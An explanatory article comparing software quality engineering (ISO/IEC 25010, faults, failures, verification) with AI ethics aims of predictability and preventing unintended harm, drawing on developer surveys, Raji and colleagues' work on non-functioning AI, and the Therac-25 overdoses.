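# AI ethics and software quality: predictability, freedom from error and the prevention of unintended harm

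## What software quality and AI ethics each ask of a system

Software quality is the degree to which a program meets the stated and implied needs of the people it serves. Engineers judge it on characteristics such as correctness, reliability and security, and they have spent decades on methods for finding errors before users do. AI ethics is a younger field that studies how people should build and use artificial intelligence. One of its main aims is to prevent unintended harm, meaning harm that neither the developer nor the user of a system meant to cause. People in both fields want systems to be predictable, consistent and accurate. How far their goals agree depends on what counts as an error, which engineers can define fairly exactly for ordinary programs.

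### Faults, failures and two ways to check a program

A specification states what a program should do. For example, the specification for a phone's alarm clock app might require the app to ring at the time and on the days the user has chosen, at the phone's current volume. Without a specification, nobody can call the app's behaviour right or wrong.

Suppose a programmer makes an app time a seven o'clock alarm by counting seven hours from midnight instead of reading the clock. Both methods give the same result on almost every night. But on the night the clocks go forward in spring, seven hours after midnight is eight o'clock, and the user wakes an hour late. The mistaken line of code is a fault, a defect inside the system. The late alarm is a failure, which means that the system did not behave as its specification requires. The fault was in the app all winter without causing a failure, and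 it may never cause one for a user who sets no alarm on Sundays.

Engineers count faults and failures separately. ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2026), a draft standard for measuring software from two international standards bodies, includes a "fault resolution rate", which is the number of faults programmers have resolved divided by the number they have detected. It also includes the mean time between failures, which is the hours of operation divided by the number of failures in that time. If the alarm app runs for a year, or 8,760 hours, and fails only on the two nights when the clocks change, its mean time between failures is 4,380 hours. Its fault resolution rate for that year could still be a perfect 1, because nobody has yet detected the line of code that counts from midnight.

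Verification checks a system against its specification. A tester verifies the alarm app by setting alarms on various days, ideally including the night the clocks change, and comparing what happens with the text. Validation checks the system against the real need, which here is to wake somebody up. If a user turns the phone's volume to zero before going to bed, the alarm goes off at seven at the phone's current volume, and so makes no sound. Verification will not find this problem, because the app does exactly what the specification requires and the mistake is in the specification itself.

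### The characteristics of a good product

The list of characteristics against which engineers judge a product is in ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2023), a standard better known by its number, ISO/IEC 25010. The current edition, of November 2023, has nine. Applied to the alarm app they come to roughly this:

| Characteristic | The alarm app has it if ... |
|---|---|
| Functional suitability | its alarms do what users need and what the specification requires |
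| Performance efficiency | it rings on time and does not drain the battery overnight |
| Compatibility | it can read the phone's calendar and does not disturb other apps |
| Interaction capability | a half-asleep person can set it and stop it without a mistake |
| Reliability | it rings every set morning, month after month |
| Security | nobody else can read or change the alarm times |
| Maintainability | programmers can find the clock-change code and alter it without breaking the rest |
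| Flexibility | it also runs on a tablet or on next year's phone |
| Safety | it warns the user in good time if it cannot ring for a dose of medicine |

Correctness in the everyday sense is a small part of the table. ISO/IEC defines functional correctness as the capability to provide accurate results. It is one of three subdivisions of functional suitability, along with completeness and appropriateness. A note to the definition of functional suitability says that functions should meet both the users' needs and the functional specification, so the silent alarm would satisfy one condition and fail the other. The 2026 measurement standard adds that users do not typically regard a system that only satisfies its requirements as high-quality.

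Reliability also has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. It is the capability to perform specified functions, under specified conditions and for a specified period, without interruptions and failures. Consistency is a weaker property, which requires only that the same task under the same conditions give the same result each time, whether right or wrong. The app that counts from midnight is consistent, even though it will be an hour late every spring.

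The 2023 edition of the standard added safety as a product characteristic. The previous edition, ISO/IEC's *Systems and software engineering* (2011), had eight product characteristics and a separate model for the outcome of using a product. That second model covered danger to people under "freedom from risk", which TMAP's *Quality characteristics*, a guide for software testers, explains as the mitigation of risk to economic status, human life, health or the environment. The 2023 edition divides safety into five parts. A safe product operates within safe limits, identifies courses of events that could expose people to unacceptable risk, puts itself in a safe mode when something fails, warns of hazards, and stays safe when engineers combine it with other components.

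That change made preventing harm part of what engineers mean by a good product, but only certain kinds of harm. The 2023 model defines safety as the capability to avoid, under defined conditions, a state that endangers human life, health, property or the environment. This does not include unequal treatment or humiliation. ISO/IEC had already used almost the same words in a 1998 definition, which still appears in *Safety (glossary)* (2025), part of SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers.

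The phrase "under defined conditions" also matters because safety in the full sense, freedom from unacceptable harm, is a property of the whole system in use, including people and surroundings. A reminder app that rings once and then stops is safe enough for somebody who takes vitamins, but the same code may not be safe enough for somebody who takes insulin.

### How a trained model differs from a written program

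All of this assumes that somebody can write down what the software should do. In the IBM Research paper *Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems*, Santhanam (2020) calls this a key assumption of traditional quality management, in which engineers document, or at least understand, each component's expected behaviour at design time and treat any departure from it as a defect.

Machine learning removes the assumption. Suppose the maker of the alarm app wants to add a feature that wakes people during light sleep. No programmer knows a rule for recognising light sleep from the movements of a phone on a mattress. So the company collects recordings from several thousand nights, has technicians label each minute as light or deep sleep, and runs an algorithm that adjusts a large set of numbers until the output matches the technicians' labels as often as possible. This produces a trained model.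 Programmers wrote the code that adjusted the numbers and the code that runs the model on the phone, but neither contains the rule the model uses to identify light sleep. The algorithm derived that rule from the data, and it exists only in the adjusted numbers.

Santhanam concludes that there is "no simple way to define a defect" in such a system. Its outputs are statistical, meaning they are right at a certain rate, so an image model that labels some cats as dogs may be doing no worse than its builders expected. But Santhanam also lists a cat's image labelled "dog" among the signs of a bug in the model. Both descriptions are reasonable, which shows how hard it is to define a defect. Nascimento, Nguyen-Duc and colleagues (2020) reviewed the literature from 1990 to 2019 in *Software engineering for artificial intelligence and machine learning software* and found that the main challenges for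 professionals were testing, AI software quality and data management.

A company can partly restore a specification by setting an accuracy rate, such as requiring the sleep model to be right for 85 per cent of the minutes in recordings the company kept out of training. Testers can verify that rate, but it changes what counts as a failure, because no single wrong output violates the specification. If the app wakes a user from deep sleep, that error is one of the permitted 15 per cent. This hardly matters for an alarm clock, but it matters more if the model reads X-rays or decides on loans, because the person who gets the wrong output bears its full consequences.

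### Where AI ethics took over the engineers' terms

The clearest case of borrowing is the ethics guidelines of the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel that the European Commission appointed. The group published a draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments and presented the final text in April 2019. The Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the official page for the document, lists seven requirements, one of which is technical robustness and safety. The other six are human control over the system, privacy and sound data handling, transparency, fair treatment of different groups, the good of society and the environment, and accountability.

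Technical robustness and safety would be familiar to a software tester. It covers resilience, security, a fallback plan for when something goes wrong, and systems that are "accurate, reliable and reproducible". Accuracy corresponds to ISO/IEC's functional correctness, reliability and security have the same names in both, and the fallback plan is close to what the 2023 standard calls "fail safe". But the purpose is ethical, since the European Commission's summary describes these properties as "the only way" to ensure that unintentional harm can be minimised and prevented.

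The expert group makes the strong claim that accuracy, reliability and reproducibility are necessary to prevent unintended harm. It does not follow that a system with these qualities will be harmless, nor did the group say so. The guidelines list robustness as one of three components of trustworthy AI, beside lawfulness and ethics. Each component is necessary but not sufficient, according to the wording reproduced in the AI Standards Hub's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*.

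The group also seems to have changed its mind about where unintentional harm comes from. In the draft that the European Commission put out for comment in December 2018, AI had to be technically robust because, even with good intentions, "a lack of technological mastery can cause unintentional harm". In the final version, AI must be robust from both a technical and a social perspective because AI systems can cause unintentional harm even with good intentions. The final version no longer attributes this harm to poor engineering, so it allows that a well-engineered system could also cause it.

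Commentators had noticed at the draft stage that the headings covered more than one thing. CSER, a research centre at Cambridge that studies existential risk, welcomed robustness and safety as requirements but observed that each is an extensive and distinct field of study. It described robustness as being about systems that are secure and can cope with errors, and safety as being about systems that do not harm their users. A system can be robust without being safe, because a program that withstands bad input can still do damage when its input is good.

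The other requirements fit the engineers' list less well. Privacy overlaps with security, and accessibility for disabled people has a counterpart under interaction capability. Fairness is not among the nine characteristics, although a related standard, ISO/IEC 25059, adapts the model to AI systems. The requirements can also conflict in ways that fixing bugs would not resolve. *European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), one reader's summary of the document, cites the expert group's example of predictive policing, where preventing harm has to be traded off against people's autonomy. Some ideas have since moved from AI ethics into software quality. Santhanam, for example, counts fairness, explainability and transparency among the new quality attributes of AI software.

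The ethical case for predictability predates the guidelines. In *The ethics of artificial intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2014) write that designing a robot arm that does not crush people is no more morally fraught than designing a flame-retardant sofa, since it takes new programming but no new ethics. But they argue that an algorithm that takes over work with a social dimension, such as judging loan applications, inherits the social requirements on whoever did that work before.

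Their example is an imaginary bank whose model recommends which mortgage applications to approve. The model never sees an applicant's race, yet it accepts white applicants and rejects equally qualified black ones. If the model can be inspected, an auditor may discover that it uses the addresses of applicants who were born in or once lived in poor districts. The authors conclude that such algorithms should be transparent to inspection, and add that it is also important for them to be "predictable to those they govern".

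The reason comes from law, where the principle of *stare decisis* has judges follow past precedent wherever they can. Bostrom and Yudkowsky admit that this looks incomprehensible to an engineer, because it binds the future to the past when technology is always improving. Yudkowsky recalls in his blog post *Free to Optimize* that he first reacted the same way, until he learned the standard rationale, which is that people have to be able to plan. Two firms, for example, can write a contract only if they know how a court will enforce it. On this view, the legal system's job is to give citizens a predictable environment in which they can improve their own lives, and that can be worth more than a somewhat better decision in each case.

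This argument does not require the decisions to be correct. If a bank applied a mediocre but stable and published rule, a family could work out whether to save for another year before applying. A bank using a more accurate model whose decisions nobody could predict would make fewer mistakes about repayment, but the family would be unable to tell whether to wait. In this case, the ethical reason for predictability favours the first bank, while the engineering reason for accuracy favours the second.

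### Three senses of predictability

The word "predictable" causes trouble partly because people use it for at least three properties. In *Ethically Aligned Design of Autonomous Systems*, a paper based on interviews with developers at five companies, Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues (2019) define predictability as whether a system "acts how we think it should do in a given situation". They add that it can also mean consistency, and give the example of an autonomous coffee machine that brews successfully 8 times out of 10, leaving its owner to wonder what happened the other two times, and why.

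Consistency means that the same input gives the same output, which is what the expert group asked for with the word "reproducible". If the coffee machine's pump cuts out at random, the machine is inconsistent. If the machine fails whenever the water tank is less than a quarter full, it is consistent, and an engineer who repeats the test at the same water level will get the same result every time. An owner who never looks at the tank cannot tell the two cases apart, because she gets 8 cups in 10 either way. Many trained models are consistent. Once training is over, an image classifier is normally a fixed calculation, so the same picture gets the same label. Chatbots are often inconsistent, because the software usually picks their words partly at random.

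For Bostrom and Yudkowsky, a system is predictable when people can foresee what it will do, which depends on the people as well as the machine. An owner who learns about the water tank can foresee every failure of the coffee machine, even though the machine hasn't changed. A model with millions of numbers inside it may behave consistently and still be predictable to no one. Predictability also depends on what people need to foresee. If each brew independently succeeds with a probability of 0.8, the owner can be fairly sure of about 290 cups in a year, but the chance of five good mornings in a row is only 0.8⁵, or about one in three.

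Bostrom and Yudkowsky describe the same gap in Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, since a machine whose moves they could predict would have played no better than they did, but they were confident that the moves would tend towards a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky expect the same of any future AI with general abilities. Its particular actions may be unpredictable "even if the programmers do everything right", so engineers will have to verify what the system is trying to do. That assurance may be enough for a chess programmer, but a family applying for a mortgage needs to foresee a single decision and gains nothing from knowing that the bank's loans do well on the whole. The chapter therefore argues for predictability but also gives a reason to expect less of it from more capable systems.

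Vakkuri and colleagues' phrase about how we think the system "should" act is also ambiguous, because "should" can refer to what we expect or what we approve of. A machine that makes tea whenever somebody presses the coffee button is predictable after the first time, but it is still wrong.

A system can also be predictable by signalling when it is likely to fail. If the coffee machine had a lamp that lit up before a bad cup, it would still brew a good one only 8 times in 10, but the owner would know when to make a drink another way. The expert group touched on this under accuracy, where the guidelines include showing how confident a system is in its output. Confidence figures are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that they match how often the system is right. They must also be lower before the bad cups than before the good ones. A display that read "80 per cent" before every cup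 would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not help the owner predict which cups would be bad.

None of these properties guarantees the others or ensures that the system does the right thing. Suppose the engineers at the imaginary bank remove every fault from the approval model. It gives the same answer to the same file, publishes an accurate confidence figure, and predicts repayment as well as the data allow. It may still turn people down because they grew up in a poor district. One can call that an error, since the bank needed a fair model and did not get one. But if every harm counts as an error, error-free software is harmless by definition, and saying so doesn't help an engineer decide what to fix. If "error" means a departure from the specification, error-free software might still cause harm, and engineers, ethicists and lawyers disagree about whether it does.

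## The developers' view: preventing harm means preventing errors

People who write AI software often start from the narrower meaning of "error". They believe that their professional duty is to deliver software that works, and that they can keep it from hurting anyone by finding and removing its errors. A developer rarely decides which hospital buys a program or what a doctor does with its output, but she has a say in how thoroughly the team tests it. Errors are the source of harm that she can control, and she is trained to deal with them.

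Researchers at the University of Jyväskylä in Finland heard versions of this view in three studies published in 2019 and 2020, before ChatGPT and the rush of AI products that followed.

### Error-free code in three healthcare projects

Vakkuri, Kemell and Abrahamsson (2019), in *Implementing Ethics in AI*, interviewed eight people from three projects in Finland that were building healthcare prototypes. The prototypes were a statistical tool for detecting social marginalisation, a speech-recognition tool to help diagnose memory illness, and an indoor navigation tool. None of the teams had a formal process for ethics, and the researchers wanted to know how developers address ethics when nobody requires them to. They noted each person's concerns and then looked for matching actions, giving more weight to the actions.

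The developers could describe various ways they prevented and handled errors. A data analyst said, "I aim to make error free software". They also took data security seriously and had company procedures and privacy law to follow. Some could imagine other ways their systems might harm people, but they had no method for addressing them. None of the three teams had discussed how its system might affect people.

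The interviewees dealt with errors only in the program code. No company had taken measures against misuse or prepared for errors and unexpected behaviour once the system was in use.

A trained model can also go wrong because of problems outside its code. For *What is Software Quality for AI Engineers?*, Golendukhina, Lenarduzzi and Felderer (2022) interviewed staff at ten small and medium-sized Austrian companies, who found it hard to separate the quality of their AI code from the quality of their data and models. Eight of the ten companies named data handling, which includes poor labelling, as their biggest problem. A speech tool can get patients' words wrong if the recordings used to train it were mislabelled, even if its code is correct.

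The developers also counted only physical harm as harm, and felt that none of their systems could cause it. The data analyst who wanted error-free software acknowledged that the marginalisation tool might affect how a region distributes funds, or lead a school to take useless action, but added that "no one is going to die because of it". It is reasonable to worry more about deaths than about wasted money. But anyone who believes that preventing harm means preventing errors would have to count it as harm when the tool overlooks a pupil who needs help, because that is an error and the pupil bears the consequences.

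### What six developers did about unpredictability

The same group's paper with the coffee machine example also reports on interviews with six respondents at five companies. All six told Vakkuri and colleagues that ethics was useful to their organisation, but that their company's AI development practices did not take it into account. They were all worried about unpredictable behaviour, however, and each could name something they did about it.

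| Company | To avoid unpredictable behaviour | In case the system makes a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| General software, over 400 employees (two respondents) | representative training data, training for the designer, deciding which errors are acceptable | react and apologise |
| Healthcare software, under 25 employees | fewer functions, less use of machine learning | collect feedback, add the mistake to the training data |
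| Software for process industry, under 25 employees | tracing errors to their root cause | pilot before full release, fix what users report |
| Consulting, over 100,000 employees | using the system only in confined spaces | pilot, cut functions, fix bugs |
| Vehicles, over 25,000 employees | validating the model | backup systems |

Most of these are ordinary engineering measures, and several would reduce harm even if nobody called them ethical. Cutting functions, for example, leaves fewer situations in which the system can surprise people. The development lead at the healthcare company said that cutting functions had reduced the number of unexplained results, and that the company had so far been able to explain all the faulty ones. Apologising is a weaker measure, and Vakkuri and colleagues took it as a sign of a lack of commitment, since a company that intends to apologise and react case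 by case has no real plan.

The respondents agreed that no system could be completely free of faults. This weakens the view that preventing errors is enough, because somebody has to deal with the errors that remain. The developers left that job to the users. They felt they had taken the measures they could, and that it was then up to the user, such as a doctor, to make an informed decision.

That is a sensible division of labour if the user can tell when the system is wrong. But the developers also believed that users would gain nothing from technical details. The chief technology officer of the process-industry company said that workers at a paper plant "don't really know what happens inside the system" and did not need to. A worker with twenty years' experience may well recognise a bad suggestion without knowing how the software produced it, but a new colleague probably won't unless the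 screen shows how uncertain the suggestion is. The designer at the consulting firm had wondered how to make such uncertainty clear to users, but had not really spoken to them and didn't know how much of a problem it was.

The respondents mostly felt responsible for delivering a product that did what the company had promised. Their reasons had more to do with money, customers and the law than with ethics. The healthcare lead, however, felt directly responsible for the well-being of some of the company's users.

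### What 211 companies answered

Six people are too few to represent an industry, so Vakkuri, Kemell and colleagues then surveyed 249 people at 211 software companies, 106 of which developed AI, for *The Current State of Industrial Practice in Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2020). Most respondents called their systems predictable, yet 34 per cent of the companies had met problems because a system did something unexpected. The researchers saw a possible contradiction, but a system can be predictable most of the time and still occasionally behave unexpectedly.

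The companies' preparations are more worrying. Only 48 per cent had a fallback plan for irregularities, and 51 per cent thought their system could not be misused, a claim that would be hard to defend for almost any program open to the public. Of those who answered the question, 49 per cent felt personally responsible for any harm their software caused. But 36 per cent of those who answered another question thought that meeting mandatory regulations was enough, and that beyond this users had to look after themselves.

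Vakkuri and colleagues had meant to find out how much more AI companies knew about ethics than other software companies. The two groups answered so similarly that the researchers combined their results and concluded that companies treat AI as just another feature. A less gloomy explanation is that any careful software company keeps documentation and a fallback plan, so the AI companies had little room to do better than the others. Either way, the survey gives no sign that building AI had made companies more careful. More than half of the sample, 111 of 211 companies, came from Finland, and the researchers doubted some of the better answers because the same companies' written comments did not support them.

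### Ethics as a non-functional requirement

If developers already know how to work from requirements, one remedy is to turn ethics into requirements. A functional requirement states what a system must do. For example, a memory test must record a patient's answers and produce a score. A non-functional requirement states how well the system must do this, or within what limits. For example, the score must appear within ten seconds, or nobody outside the clinic may read it. Reliability and security are usually written as non-functional requirements.

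Vakkuri and colleagues suggest that developers could treat ethics as a non-functional requirement too, because it is easier to manage once it is tangible. The product owner, who decides what a team works on next, would add ethical items to the team's task list. They cite an estimate that 90 per cent of the work in an AI project is the same as in any other software project, so ethics can go through the same process as everything else. They also warn companies against handing ethics to a committee or a single employee, or leaving it to developers who have no method for it.

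The group's own interviews give the proposal some support. Of the three healthcare teams, only the one building the marginalisation tool worked to keep its data and algorithms transparent, and it did so because the project formally required it. Developers on the memory project recognised that transparency might matter but did not pursue it because nobody had required it. However, the healthcare lead in the five-company study said that strict regulations meant such matters came "as a given", so people at the company thought about ethics even less.

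If the team behind the memory test followed the advice, it could require that the error rate for people with a strong regional accent be no more than two percentage points above the rate for everyone else. Testers can verify that, and if the tool fails, the team knows what to fix before release. The test might also harm somebody who takes it alone at home, gets a low score and panics. The team could require the tool to show a nurse's telephone number beside every low score. Testers can verify that the number appears, but only validation with real users would show whether it calms anyone down. But the team will write neither requirement unless somebody first raises the harm, and none of the three projects had held that discussion. The proposal therefore helps a team only with harms that it has already recognised.

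A newer survey shows how far practice has moved in this direction. *Ethics Practices in AI Development* (Baldwin, Ghanavati and Woersdoerfer, 2025) reports the responses of 414 practitioners in 43 countries, collected in August and September 2024. Of the 34 requirements analysts who answered questions about ethics in the specifications they write, about 56 per cent said they always or often included ethical principles, and 24 per cent said they rarely or never did. Twenty of the 34 thought ethics requirements improved a project's outcome, but ten thought they hindered it. A team that sees a requirement as a hindrance may well drop it when a deadline approaches.

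The analysts also favoured some principles over others. Two thirds of those in North America and 89 per cent of those in Europe named data protection as a top priority. These groups are small, but the choice makes sense because privacy law had already turned data protection into concrete duties. Fairness has not been spelled out in this way, so somebody on the team has to decide what it means before a tester can check it.

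### Whether developers still think this way

In the same survey, more than two thirds of the respondents with experience of developing AI said that they always or often considered ethical principles in their work. This seems very different from the response of the six developers, who all answered no, but the questions and samples differ too much for a direct comparison. People filling in a survey about ethics may also overstate how ethical they are.

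Their methods have changed less. According to Baldwin and colleagues, the most common ways of reducing ethical risk were technical, such as cleaning data of bias, monitoring performance and testing. Contingency plans, work with experts, and ethical and privacy impact assessments were among the least common. When the researchers asked developers how they reduced bias, 60 per cent said they evaluated the model's results and 49 per cent said they used diverse training data. These developers look for errors well beyond the code and treat bias as something to fix, which is a change from the healthcare projects of 2019. But they still look for harm mostly by examining the product rather than the people it affects.

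Quality assurance engineers, whose job is to prevent errors, were among the respondents in this survey least familiar with laws and official guidelines on AI, and they gave little attention to most ethical principles apart from privacy. This suggests that preventing harm is not the same as preventing errors, but the finding is weak because only 20 of these engineers had experience of AI development.

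The survey makes it hard to tell whether developers still leave the remaining errors to users, because its question about who was responsible for following ethical principles did not list users as an answer. Sixty-four per cent of managers named the development team, and the same share named upper management. One manager said that the company builds what the client requires and that "we cannot control the end usage".

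Many developers now build products by adapting a model that another organisation has trained. Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025), in *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, analysed interviews with 16 such developers and surveyed another 86. When the interviewers asked about "AI safety", the developers talked about invented answers, privacy leaks, biased output and unreliable models. However, the interviewers also steered people back to technical failures whenever they brought up carbon emissions or superintelligence, which weakens the interviews as evidence for the developers' view.

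Fourteen of the 16 developers described testing their models for failures, but only three described working out who the users would be and what might be sensitive for them. In the survey, collecting users' feedback about failures was the least common practice, partly because developers often see it as outside a software engineer's job.

Developers in the survey also rated irresponsible or unintended use as the least important of the risks. Gao and colleagues found such use in 30.9 per cent of 874 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near-harms. The ranking is weak evidence, because the scores ranged only from 4.21 to 4.56 out of 5. But it fits with the lack of early questions about users, since a developer who hasn't asked who will use a product will find it hard to guess how they might misuse it.

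Some of these developers also found new ways to shift responsibility. One mentioned disclaimers in the documentation as a way around it. Another noted that many people choose models from Meta and said "You don't really need to think too much about the ethical side". Developers in the Finnish interviews had relied on users to catch what they missed, and here some also relied on the model's supplier.

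By 2026 developers were also writing instructions for coding agents, AI systems that write and change code with varying degrees of independence. For *Ethics by Configuration*, Gao, Banyongrakkul and colleagues (2026) collected 40,079 files that configure these agents from 8,893 projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They used two language models to look for statements that matched Australia's official AI ethics principles, checked the models' output against human judgements, and found such statements in 39.4 per cent of the files.

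Accountability mostly meant that a human had to approve what the agent did, and transparency mostly meant that the agent had to explain its work and report it honestly. A tester would call both quality assurance, because they let a second person catch a mistake before it reaches the product. Gao and colleagues accept that some of the statements may reflect good engineering rather than an ethical motive. The statements mainly concerned developers, maintainers and others involved in the project, less often the users of the finished software, and rarely society or the environment. The study did not test whether the agents follow the instructions.

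## The case that AI harms people mainly when it does not work

The developers in those interviews and surveys looked for errors because they could control them. Raji, Kumar and two colleagues in the United States also put errors first, but out of concern for the people who suffer from them. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), they argue that many AI systems in use do not work, and that scholars, journalists and policymakers pay too little attention to this.

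In Michigan, a system called MIDAS falsely flagged more than 20,000 people for unemployment benefit fraud. One of them, Brian Russell, had two young children to support and had to file for bankruptcy. The state took two years to clear him. RealPage, a tool that screens tenants for landlords, attached a false arrest record to Davone Jackson, who lost his place in low-income housing and spent nearly a year in a small motel room with his nine-year-old daughter. The fraud accusation and the arrest record were both false, so we can see what went wrong without a theory of fairness.

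### The question that ethical debate skips

Raji and colleagues say that in most debate about AI ethics, people assume the system works and discuss on what terms it should be used. They call this the functionality assumption and find it even among critics of AI. For example, auditors of AI hiring tools rarely mention whether the tool can tell good candidates from bad ones. They mainly check the four-fifths rule, under which a protected group's selection rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. A tool that chose people by lottery would pass the audit if there were enough applicants.

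The same assumption underlies some work on explanations. A bank might tell a rejected applicant what to change before she applies again, but this helps her only if the model's decision was based on factors related to repaying a loan. Researchers who look for the best balance between accuracy and fairness also assume that the model was accurate before they made it fairer.

The argument for asking first whether a product works is that the answer can end the discussion. A product that does not work has no benefits to weigh against its drawbacks. If it does work, people have to weigh the two and may disagree about the balance. Whether a product works is also often easier to measure than whether it is just. People who may never agree on how strictly to check welfare claims can still agree that Russell did not commit fraud.

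Raji and colleagues started from a database of more than 800 incidents and controversies and kept 283, from 2012 to 2021, in which a failure of the technology had caused the reported harm. Their selection shows that AI can fail in many ways, but it leaves out harm done by systems that worked, so it does not establish that malfunction causes most of the harm AI does. That would require a count of all incidents by cause.

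### Four classes of failure

The authors sorted these failures into four classes.

| Class | Kinds of failure |
|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | the task makes no sense, or the data it needs do not exist |
| Engineering failures | bad design, bad implementation, missing safety features |
| Failures after deployment | changed conditions, deliberate attacks, uses nobody planned for |
| Failures of communication | false claims about a product, or selling it for a job it cannot do reliably |

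In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced a paper that claimed to infer criminality from a person's appearance "with no racial bias". Debugging could not make such a system work, because a person's face does not reveal whether they will commit a crime. Raji and colleagues do not identify anyone this system harmed. They also count many predictive policing tools as impossible in practice, because these would need accurate data on when and where crimes occur. Victims do not report every crime, and police find more crime where they patrol more. People who live on a heavily patrolled street may therefore get even more police attention only because police patrolled it heavily before.

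In 2011 Idaho attempted to build an algorithm to set limits on Medicaid assistance for people with developmental and intellectual disabilities, and the result was an engineering failure. Some of them suddenly had their allowances cut drastically. When the American Civil Liberties Union asked how the state had calculated the new amounts, it learned only that the method was a trade secret. A class action forced the state to disclose it. The developers had thrown out two thirds of their historical records because of data-entry errors and data that made no sense, and had built the formula on the rest. The officials who reviewed appeals could not correct the results because they felt they lacked both the authority and the expertise to question them.

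Some systems fail because people use them in ways the designers did not prepare for. Las Vegas police used unsuitable photographs in almost half of their facial recognition searches in one year, which greatly increased the chance of a false match. A false match can put an innocent person in jail. This happened to Robert Williams, whom police wrongfully arrested, though it is unclear from the paper whether a poor photograph was to blame.

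ScaleFactor, a start-up, claimed to have AI that could replace accountants for small businesses. According to former employees, dozens of human accountants did most of the work. Some customers received books full of errors and had to hire accountants again or fix the errors themselves. Amazon's communication failure was less blatant. When the American Civil Liberties Union used the default setting of Amazon's facial recognition product to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots, it got 28 false matches. Amazon replied that police should set the confidence threshold at 95 or 99 per cent. But its marketing had used 80 or 85 per cent, and at least one police client said it did not know that it had to change the default.

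### From a fault to an injury: the Therac-25

The Therac-25, a radiation machine for cancer patients, contained no AI, but its history shows in unusual detail how a software fault can injure people. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) uses lawsuits and government records to reconstruct six massive overdoses that the machine gave between June 1985 and January 1987.

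The machine had two modes. For shallow tumours it produced a beam of electrons, which magnets spread over the treatment area. For deeper ones it turned the electrons into X-rays. This took about 100 times the beam current, because a filter in the beam's path absorbed much of the beam. A turntable moved the right equipment into place for each mode. The main danger was that the strong beam would come on while the filter was out of the way.

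The previous model, the Therac-20, guarded against this with independent circuits and mechanical interlocks, which keep the beam off unless the parts are in a safe position. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), decided to replace many of these safeguards with software checks on the Therac-25. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10⁻¹¹, or one in 100 billion, without justification.

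On 21 March 1986, an operator at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter, pressed the return key to move past the other entries and was back at the bottom of the screen within eight seconds.

The program was running several routines at once. One had already read the "x", loaded the beam settings for X-rays and started to set the magnets, which took about eight seconds. It should have detected any edit during that time, but a coding mistake made it stop checking after the first of several short waits. Another routine read the corrected letter and moved the turntable to the position for electrons, so the beam and the turntable were now in different modes. Programmers call this kind of error a race condition, meaning that the result depends on the order in which parallel processes finish. The software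 apparently had no check for the mismatch, and no independent interlock stopped the beam.

The screen read "beam ready", and the operator turned the beam on. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual did not explain, and a dose reading far below what she had requested. Interruptions were common on these machines and had never hurt anyone at the centre, so she pressed the key to proceed. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken. He had felt something like an electric shock and was getting up to fetch help when the second dose hit him. Simulations later suggested that he had received 16,500 to 25,000 rads, roughly 90 to 140 times the 180 he was due. He died of complications five months later.

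By then AECL had had several warnings. After the first overdose, in Georgia in June 1985, a hospital physicist asked whether the machine could produce an electron beam without spreading it, and the company's engineers told him it could not. After the second, in Ontario, AECL blamed a small switch, although it could not reproduce the fault, and claimed that its repair had made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. The Canadian regulator and the clinic asked for an independent interlock, which AECL did not install. A hospital in Yakima, Washington, reported a suspected overdose in January 1986, and AECL replied that no malfunction of the machine could have caused the injury. In Tyler, according to the hospital's physicist, AECL's staff said they knew of no overdoses.

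The machine went back into service in Tyler, where the same fault fatally injured a second patient on 11 April. The physicist, Fritz Hager, then practised with the operator until he could type fast enough to produce Malfunction 54 at will. AECL's own engineer could not reproduce it until Hager told him he had to type quickly.

The Therac-20 contained the same fault that killed patients in Texas, but its independent circuits kept the beam off when the fault occurred. At the University of Chicago, where students trained on a Therac-20, the fault was only a nuisance, tripping fuses and breakers whenever a new class began making unusual edits.

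The accidents fit the argument of Raji and colleagues well in one respect, since everyone involved wanted the patients to get the prescribed dose. But they also show that removing a single error can do little to prevent harm. In January 1987 a different software fault caused another fatal overdose at Yakima. Leveson and Turner conclude that "there will always be another bug" and that engineers must make the whole system safe despite errors in its software. Raji and colleagues allow for this by counting missing safety features as failures, so a machine "works" in their sense only if it can also cope with some of its own mistakes. Engineers have been slow to apply this lesson. In *The Therac-25*, her review of the field thirty years later, Leveson writes that software often controls the hardware backups that survive.

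### What regulators can do before anyone agrees on values

In May 1986 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, declared the Therac-25 defective and ordered AECL to produce a plan to fix it. The agency did not have to settle an ethical dispute first. Raji and colleagues want regulators to treat AI the same way. They write, "Where AI doesn't work, suddenly regulatory authority is easy to find."

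Their main example is the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, which can act against misleading claims about a product without showing that the seller meant to deceive. It can also act against a practice that is likely to cause substantial injury if consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury and no benefit outweighs it. A product that does not work has little benefit to outweigh the injury. Discrimination cases become easier too, because a tool that disadvantages a protected group must at least predict what its user claims it predicts. If it does not, the court does not have to decide how much inequality is too much.

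Product liability is a less certain route. It lets injured people sue even if they never bought the product, which would help someone like Jackson, but Raji and colleagues admit that as of 2022 defective software had never led to a product liability verdict. They expect courts to have less trouble with a system that lacks a basic function than with one that fails in rare situations.

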